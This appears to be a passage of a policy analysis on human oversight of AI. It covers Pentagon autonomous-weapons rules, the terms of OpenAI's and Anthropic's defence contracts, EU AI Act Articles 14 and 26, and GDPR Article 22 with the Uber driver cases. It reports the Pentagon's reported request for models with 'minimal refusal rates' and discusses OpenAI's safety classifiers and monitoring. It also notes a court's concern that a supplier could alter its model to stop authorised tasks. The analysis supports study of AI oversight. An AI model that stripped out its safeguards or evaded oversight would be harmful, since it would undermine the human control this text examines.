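The defensive exemptions are easy to justify. When twenty missiles are approaching a ship, the crew has no time to approve each interception, and the targets are not people. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons probably covers far more of what the Pentagon buys. Its definitions matter because a service that classifies its drone as semi-autonomous avoids both reviews. Pentagon purchasing rules must require the service to document that classification, so there should be a record. However, the working group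 doesn't advise on whether a weapon needs review unless the service asks.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date for waivers or require a later review of the weapon. A country at war could describe most of its new weapons as urgent. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the duties to test the weapon, train its operators and obey the law of war remain.

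### Should "appropriate" stay undefined?

The American government left the word "appropriate" open on purpose. According to Just Security, its mission to the United Nations explained in a 2016 statement that the right level of human judgment depends on where the weapon operates, what it does, how much time there is to engage, and how it might fail. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles over open sea has little else to hit, but the same gun beside a civilian airport could kill hundreds of people. Yet requiring human approval for each shot everywhere would leave the ship almost defenceless.

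Many campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Just Security considers it equally ambiguous, and "meaningful" leaves as much room for argument as "appropriate". But "control" suggests that somebody can still affect the attack while it is happening, whereas a commander could arguably exercise "judgment" entirely beforehand, by deciding where and when to release the drone and what it may attack.

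The criticism in Just Security is mostly about the definitions. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones break the law of war in doing so. Another concern in the article is that the directive doesn't specify how tightly bounded a target group must be. That is true for hard cases like the scattered tanks, but a target group defined as "any armoured vehicle" would clearly fail, because the directive excludes general classes of target.

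Secrecy is a bigger problem than the wording. The Pentagon's reviewers may have developed a strict and consistent practice since 2012, but the public can't see it. Just Security takes the directive to mean that the military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though it found no official statement that none are in use. That reading is generous, because the directive permits such weapons once the officials approve them.

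America's allies use similar language. Britain's 2022 defence AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 AI principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as the Pentagon's own AI principles had a year earlier. More than fifty states have endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, launched by the United States in 2023, under which personnel should exercise "appropriate care". None of these texts specifies how much human involvement is required, so an American supplier could not find a stricter definition in allied policy.

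### The revision ordered in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. That period ended in early September.

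The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public version. It may have missed the deadline, or finished a revision without releasing it. Meanwhile, its plans for autonomous forces have progressed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed in the autumn.

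Congress could put requirements for human judgment into a statute, which the Pentagon could not rewrite by itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. The committee reported its draft on 16 June, and the House of Representatives passed its own version on 22 July. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged negotiators to include "robust guardrails" in the final bill.

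The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December without a summary showing whether its rules on autonomous weapons had been kept. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains sections that promote autonomy, including operational requirements for uncrewed boats and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Congress had not yet passed it when the committee released the text.

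### The limit in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. The next day it published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), together with three "red lines" under which its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system.

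The contract's language on weapons is weaker than OpenAI's red line. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", as Google's later deal does. It prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", a condition the red line doesn't have. Similarly, it reserves other high-stakes decisions for a human only if those same rules already require human approval.

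The Pentagon therefore decides much of what the limit covers. OpenAI's model may not independently direct a weapon if Pentagon policy requires human control over it, but if the Pentagon drops that requirement, the restriction disappears unless a law or regulation also requires human control. OpenAI wouldn't have to agree to the change or, as far as the published extracts show, be told about it.

It is also unclear how often Pentagon policy requires "human control". Nuclear weapons are a fairly clear case, because American policy reserves the decision to use them for people. But Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow appropriate human judgment, without using the phrase "human control", and it lets officials approve weapons that select their own targets. If they approved the drone that attacks any tank of a certain model, the Pentagon could argue that its policy doesn't require human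 control over the choice of each tank, and that OpenAI's model may therefore direct the drone. A lawyer for OpenAI could answer that the duty to allow appropriate judgment amounts to a requirement of human control. The wording leaves room for both arguments, which most readers wouldn't expect of a red line.

OpenAI anticipated part of this objection. It says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so its systems must be used in line with current standards even if the government later changes them. The contract does cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the revision that NSPM-11 ordered would not loosen the contract.

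But the dated citation appears in the sentence that requires rigorous verification, validation and testing before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", which could mean the policy of February 2026 or whatever policy applies when the Pentagon uses the system. The years in the names of the surveillance laws are also weak evidence that the contract freezes those laws. Congress has amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 many times, and nobody would take the year in its title to mean the original text. The unpublished parts of the contract may contain a clause that freezes all these references, which would make OpenAI's position much stronger.

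Even if the contract's reference were fixed entirely to the 2023 directive, it would preserve only what that directive contains, including the power to approve autonomous weapons and the urgent-need waiver. The date best protects the testing requirements. If a revised directive let the Pentagon field AI weapons with less testing, OpenAI could argue that the contract still requires the 2023 standard. This protection matters because badly tested software could kill people whom no commander meant to attack, but the testing requirements don't put a person in control of a weapon that has passed its tests.

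OpenAI was able to get more definite wording on surveillance than on weapons. The first version of the surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under almost any constraint. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including tracking them with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that the Pentagon calls incidental, and the clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws". But it describes the forbidden conduct itself, whereas the weapons clause refers to Pentagon policy.

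### Technical safeguards and "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It runs the models only on cloud servers and keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the training, filters and monitoring that govern what a model will do. Its classifiers, programs that screen how people use a model, are meant to let OpenAI verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearance work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

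These arrangements give OpenAI far more insight than Google reportedly has on classified networks. But a request to rank buildings by importance could serve an air strike or a relief effort, and a classifier can't easily distinguish the two. OpenAI describes its staff as "in the loop", but it doesn't claim that they approve each use, which is what the phrase usually means. They assist the government, help improve the systems and provide what OpenAI calls "additional assurance".

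OpenAI's main technical argument is that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because the models run only in the cloud and such weapons would need one running on the device itself. This is convincing for a drone that must keep working after the enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. Just Security expects that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon, and cloud-only deployment would be a weaker barrier to that kind of autonomy.

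In September 2026, Pentagon records raised doubts about how firmly OpenAI had kept to its safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, which the outlet obtained through its freedom-of-information lawsuit. The deliverables included "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. A separate document that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to this version.

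An OpenAI spokesman said that the document was an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the clause, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard that, and said days later that it was not the final version. The Pentagon then said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, had asked for final documents only, and nothing it received was labelled a draft. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

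The records show that the Pentagon wanted such models, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply them. A model with a low refusal rate could also still have safeguards, because it could answer most military questions while OpenAI's classifiers looked for forbidden uses. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". Outsiders have only the two parties' statements to rely on, and one party has already contradicted itself. Releasing the final section would settle what OpenAI agreed to.

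### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had terms that barred national security customers from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Unlike OpenAI's weapons clause, these restrictions didn't depend on what Pentagon policy required.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th, according to a later court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). OpenAI made its own deal the following day and publicly opposed punishing Anthropic.

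As the legal blog Notice & Comment notes, the Pentagon invoked a rarely used law on supply-chain security, though it could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a company because its products might allow spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic warned that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying the supposedly dangerous model for up to six months.

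The Pentagon made two designations under different statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The company has won one and lost the other.

In California, a federal judge suspended one designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the judge had paid too little attention to the military's side. He said that when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology, commanders cannot be sure the technology will work when they need it. He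 had also filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard that case and in April refused to suspend the designation while it was pending. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring Anthropic's products from defence work, despite the ruling in California.

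The majority's reasoning could affect OpenAI, which also keeps control over how its models behave. If the Pentagon came to distrust OpenAI, it could argue that this control creates the same risk. OpenAI's contract, which the Pentagon accepted, would make that argument harder. But any supplier considering enforcing its own reading of "human control" now has to take into account what happened to Anthropic.

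On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse's main evidence is that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

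## The EU AI Act's human oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing. The European Parliament and Council adopted it as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), and it applies in all 27 member states. Article 14 requires companies that sell "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use it to appoint competent people to do so. Outside authorities can demand records and impose fines under the Act, whereas Google and the Pentagon judge their own compliance. Neither article defines how much oversight is enough, and neither applies before December 2027.

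The Act separates the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it when hiring, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

### Why a ranking tool is high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

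Under draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026, the supermarket's tool can be high-risk even if it only advises and a recruiter makes every decision. A person's involvement can't change a system's purpose or the area in which it is used, so it has no effect on whether the system is high-risk, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. High-risk systems are subject to several duties, including oversight. The draft's examples of such systems include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates where the scores are the primary input to the decision, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

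The Commission's position that a human in the loop does not take a tool out of the high-risk class is sensible. Otherwise, every seller could add a nominal approver and avoid all the high-risk requirements, including the duty to make that approver's oversight effective.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk category, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. Hogan Lovells notes that human involvement can help to show that one of these conditions applies, but a system that profiles people never qualifies. Software that converts CVs into a common format might be exempt. A tool that uses personal data to score individual applicants' suitability is profiling them, so it stays high-risk. According to Faegre Drinker, the draft's examples of hiring software that is not high-risk include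 a program that flags discriminatory words in job advertisements.

An employer could also ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs instead of using a specialist tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a chatbot as high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the marketing promotes the chatbot for that use.

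If the maker has excluded hiring, the supermarket may become the provider by using the chatbot to hire, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. The supermarket would then have the design duties as well as the user's duties. It might get little help with them, because the Act doesn't require a maker to hand over its documentation if the maker has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

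### What the provider must build

Under Article 14, whose current text appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. With a tool that ranks job applicants, the main risk is discrimination. For instance, the tool might mark applicants down for career gaps, which would hurt mothers more than others. A manager might also foreseeably misuse the tool by rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.

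The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a company that sells software for scoring job applications could hide the scores until the recruiter has read a sample of applications, or it could tell employers in the instructions to read a sample first. The second option is cheaper for the provider but works only if employers follow the instructions.

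The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They can understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor how it works, so that they notice anomalies. The software company might disclose that its scores are less reliable for foreign qualifications, and show how the average score changes from week to week.
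- They can remain aware of automation bias. The cheapest measure is a warning next to the ranking.
- They can interpret the output correctly. A recruiter needs to know whether a score of 80 predicts good performance in the job or only means that the applicant ranks above 80% of the others.
- They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The tool needs a way to move an applicant up the list and a way to process an application without a score.
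- They can intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar. For a ranking tool, a safe state presumably means that pending applications wait for a person, and that the tool stops sending rejections.

Article 14 requires the provider to make all this possible, but it doesn't require anyone to use these abilities, so a recruiter who can override every ranking might never do so. The article also doesn't generally require a human in the loop. Under Article 14 alone, the tool could send out rejections by itself while a recruiter watched, although EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions.

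The provider's strongest defence is the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider could argue that a detailed explanation of every score would be disproportionate for a job stacking shelves. But a regulator could point to the word "effectively". If recruiters can't tell a good ranking from a bad one with the information on their screens, they arguably can't oversee the tool effectively, whatever controls it has.

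### The two-person check for biometric identification

Article 14 sets a minimum number of human reviewers for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a stadium lawfully uses such a system to spot banned fans, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the stewards act on it.

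This is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and an inspector could confirm compliance by looking for two names on each record. The rule is less strict about how well the reviewers check the match. Both may see the same high match score and trust it for the same reason, and the word "separately" doesn't clearly bar the second reviewer from knowing what the first decided.

The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the police can't grant themselves the exception. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. But the exception covers the users whose mistakes can harm people most, since a false match by the police may lead to an arrest.

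Article 26 also limits police searches of recorded footage for a suspect. Police need authorisation within 48 hours from a court or another authority whose decisions are binding, unless they are making an initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the AI system's output.

### What the employer must staff and record

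Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, the supermarket, as the employer, must take measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the provider's instructions. It must also assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements rule out people who would review in name only. A temp who has never hired anyone lacks competence, and a junior clerk whose manager reverses every objection lacks authority. A recruiter with no time to read the files arguably lacks support.

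The supermarket must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool may endanger people's rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and promptly inform the provider (or distributor) and the authorities. To the extent that the supermarket controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It might break this duty if it gave the tool the files of its past managers as models of success and nearly all of those managers were men.

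A deployer that uses a tool listed in Annex III to make or assist decisions about people, including applicants, must tell them about it. An employer that introduces high-risk AI at the workplace must first inform the affected workers and their representatives. A public employer must also check that the system is in an EU database before using it and write an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, which most private employers don't have to do.

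Records matter most once someone challenges a decision. The supermarket must keep the tool's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they are under its control. If the tool runs on the software company's servers, that company may hold some of the logs instead. Article 26 doesn't expressly require the supermarket to record how long a recruiter spent on a file, whether the recruiter disagreed with the ranking, or why. This information will be recorded only if the provider designs the logs to capture it or the supermarket decides to keep it. An article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives good advice that goes somewhat further than the Act's text. It advises smaller companies to have evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system, and of how staff escalate problems.

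### The choices the text leaves open

At two minutes per application, reading all 2,000 would take one recruiter about 67 hours, which would remove most of the reason for buying the tool. The supermarket will probably have the recruiter read only the top 200, which takes less than seven hours. The recruiter can then remove a weak applicant from the shortlist but will never see a strong one ranked 1,500th. Reading a random sample of the low-ranked applications would catch some of these mistakes. Neither article expressly requires a sample or limits the number of applications per reviewer, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

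The Act sensibly sets no required rate of overrides. If recruiters had to reverse 5% of the rankings, they would reverse some correct ones to meet the quota. But without a quota, an employer isn't in breach just because a recruiter never disagrees with the tool.

The training requirement is similarly open, since Article 26 doesn't specify any hours, syllabus or test. In July 2026 EU lawmakers softened a separate duty on AI literacy, which they considered too burdensome, particularly for small firms. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee "any specific level" of it. The amendment didn't change Article 26, so people who oversee a high-risk system still need the "necessary" training. An employer therefore couldn't rely on the amendment alone to defend a one-hour video for recruiters who oversee such a system.

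*Human oversight of AI systems*, by lawyers at In Principle, finds that the Act clearly calls for human oversight in general but is less clear about the duties of those who use AI. Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid, because the same two articles of the Act cover tools for hiring, exam marking and robot-assisted surgery.

The provider's instructions can turn a vague standard into a specific rule for its customers. If the software company writes that a recruiter should read 100 randomly chosen low-ranked applications in every round, the supermarket has to do so, because Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions. The provider may prefer lenient instructions, because demanding ones reduce the savings it is selling. But demanding instructions also protect it when something goes wrong, because it can blame an employer that didn't follow them. The worst outcome is instructions so demanding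 that no customer could realistically follow them, which would protect the provider from blame without helping applicants.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the human in the loop needs "a real job" and that oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later. Careful review may save the employer money if it prevents lawsuits, but an applicant who never learns why the supermarket turned her down is unlikely to sue, and in that case the employer saves money by not reviewing her file.

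### Standards, guidelines and self-assessment

The Act relies on technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing "harmonised standards" for high-risk AI at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a system following it meets the corresponding requirements. A standard could specify, for example, how a provider should test whether users notice the system's errors.

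CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, published that month, covers providers' quality management. The others, including any on human oversight, were still in development. Even a good standard may not specify how many recruiters the supermarket needs, because these standards deal mainly with how providers design and document their systems.

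Who writes the standards also matters, because if a standard ends up defining adequate oversight, its writers will have decided something that the legislature left open. Standards bodies rely heavily on experts from industry, and their drafts are hard for outsiders to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission to make the process more transparent.

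The Commission's guidelines are a second source of detail, but the May draft covers only whether a system is high-risk. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the draft came out after several delays. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

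The Commission will explain the requirements themselves in separate guidelines. The July amendments require these to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, so they must address employers' duties too. The amendments set no date for this part of the guidance, although under their preamble the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time". The guidelines won't be binding, but member states must take them into account in their rules on penalties and enforcement.

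A provider, such as the seller of a hiring tool, makes the first judgement on whether its own product meets Article 14 and declares that it does. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body. Google is in a similar position under its AI Principles, but a provider under the Act must write down its reasoning. Its technical documentation has to show that the system complies, and national authorities can demand to see it. A company that never considered how recruiters would notice bad rankings will have difficulty producing convincing documentation afterwards.

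The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, who suggests that organisations planning their oversight take cues from EU data protection law. This is practical because regulators and courts have been interpreting that law for years.

### Inspections, complaints and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, will enforce most of these duties. They can investigate a provider or deployer, require it to correct a problem, and take a system off the market. Losing the right to sell its only product would probably be worse for the software company than a fine.

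If the same company or group develops both the tool and the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider. If Google sold a supermarket a hiring tool based on Gemini, the AI Office would oversee Google and national authorities would oversee the supermarket. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and order access to a system. It must publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies, whereas the Pentagon does not publish the decisions from its weapons reviews.

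Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, under the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The authority must take the complaint into account, but a rejected applicant isn't entitled to a ruling on her own case. She may also be entitled to an explanation from the employer of the tool's role in the decision, but these provisions don't let her demand the logs or the technical documentation. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can obtain documents it needs for its work through the market surveillance authority, and might then find a pattern that no single applicant could see.

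The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the July amendments extended this treatment to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. In the hiring example, a supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum of €60 million for failing to staff its oversight properly. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million that designed the tool badly faces at most €150,000, even if dozens of large employers use it. Member states set the detailed penalty rules, which may also include warnings and non-monetary measures.

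The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means, as the European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines. A fined employer could challenge the penalty in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice what "necessary support" requires. Companies can also ask the Court to cancel or reduce fines from the AI Office. The duties start in December 2027, so the first judgment on Article 14 is unlikely before 2029.

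### The postponement

The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and some guides still give the old date. For example, Inhumain's *EU AI Act Fines and Penalties* gives August 2026 as the start date for penalties for high-risk systems.

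Lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the standards weren't ready and many member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The law firm William Fry finds this justification defensible and notes that the duties themselves have not materially changed. The logic is hard to fault, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what effective oversight meant, with no authority in some countries to ask. But the delay leaves the people whom the tools assess without the protection of these duties in the meantime. In November 2026, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

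The high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly, and this exemption could matter for longer than the delay. Under the amendment's preamble, one lawful sale before those dates exempts every later copy of the same type and model. If the software company sells its ranking tool to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool to others for years without meeting Article 14, and those employers won't owe the duties in Article 26. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline.

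Most AI products change often, so many will lose this protection with their first major redesign. But the provider initially decides whether an update is significant, and it now has a reason to describe its updates as minor. An applicant ranked by such a tool must rely on other laws, chiefly discrimination law and data protection law, which already applies.

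## When human involvement counts under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as the refusal of a loan or a job. Article 22 does not apply if a person really takes part in the decision, so companies have a reason to add a reviewer in name only. (Under the AI Act, by contrast, a hiring tool stays high-risk no matter who reviews its rankings.) Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out what a reviewer must do to count.

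### What a company gains by adding a reviewer

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. It must also tell her that it makes automated decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. Solely automated decisions outside the three situations are therefore unlawful even if nobody objects.

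Human review therefore matters at two points, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils. Review before a decision determines whether the decision is solely automated. Data protection law can also require a company to provide human review, for instance when a person contests an automated decision.

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 1,000 loan applications a week. If the bank sends out the refusals automatically, it needs one of the three grounds and must offer every applicant a human review. If a clerk first clicks "confirm" on each refusal, and this counts as human involvement, the bank has no duties under Article 22. At 30 seconds per click, this takes a clerk about eight hours a week. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including its rules on accuracy and fairness, but applicants lose the right to have somebody reconsider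 their case.

Article 22 is limited to solely automated decisions for a good reason. Software contributes to almost every decision that a bank or a public office makes, and the provision wasn't written to stop a manager from glancing at a credit score before interviewing an applicant. But the limit means that whether Article 22 applies depends on the company's own initial judgment of whether a decision is solely automated, which it bases on facts about its staff that outsiders rarely see.

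### Authority and competence

The EU's data protection regulators adopted guidelines on this question in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber cases, summarises them as requiring more than symbolic involvement by a human who has the authority and competence to change the decision. The regulators also warn companies against fabricating human involvement. They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and the company to record in its impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

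An inspector can check authority and competence fairly easily, by seeing whether the bank's software lets the clerk approve a loan it has refused and whether her training covered what the score measures. But a clerk with both may still confirm all 1,000 refusals without opening a file. The instruction to consider all the relevant data is meant to prevent this, but nobody can tell afterwards whether she followed it unless she or the software kept a record.

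The Netherlands has more detailed guidance. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, drew on court decisions, scientific literature and the AI Act's article on human oversight. The regulator published the final version in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used. This is a useful addition, because a clerk who sees only the score and the data behind it can do little more than repeat the calculation. The clerk might decide differently after reading a letter explaining that the applicant missed payments while in hospital.

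### Uber's two reviewers

The best-known test of these ideas came from four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. They said software had effectively dismissed them, depriving them of a vital source of income without a chance to respond.

Uber answered that people had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then decided whether to close the account, following internal protocols that required them to also examine other facts and circumstances. On paper this satisfies much of the regulators' guidance, and the number of reviewers matches the AI Act's two-person check for biometric identification.

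In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found meaningful human involvement in Uber's decisions to close accounts. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this on 4 April 2023 for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had broken Article 22 by deciding their cases solely by automated means. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The reviewers worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), and the court had no examples or figures showing that they ever based a decision on a conversation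 with a blocked driver. The court found that Uber had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he didn't dispute this. The court thought the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

Both courts asked whether the human involvement was meaningful, and they differed mainly over what proof they required. The district court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference to these drivers. The appeal court's approach fits the GDPR better, because the regulation requires companies to show that they comply with its basic principles. Only this approach discourages nominal review, since any company can write a protocol telling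 staff to review decisions carefully.

An interview is still imperfect evidence. A reviewer can hold one after making up his mind, and a careful reviewer may not need one if the location data plainly show that a trip never took place. But an interview gives the reviewer information the software didn't have, and it leaves a record. A company that prefers to review files without interviews would presumably need notes made at the time, showing what the reviewer looked at and why he agreed with the software.

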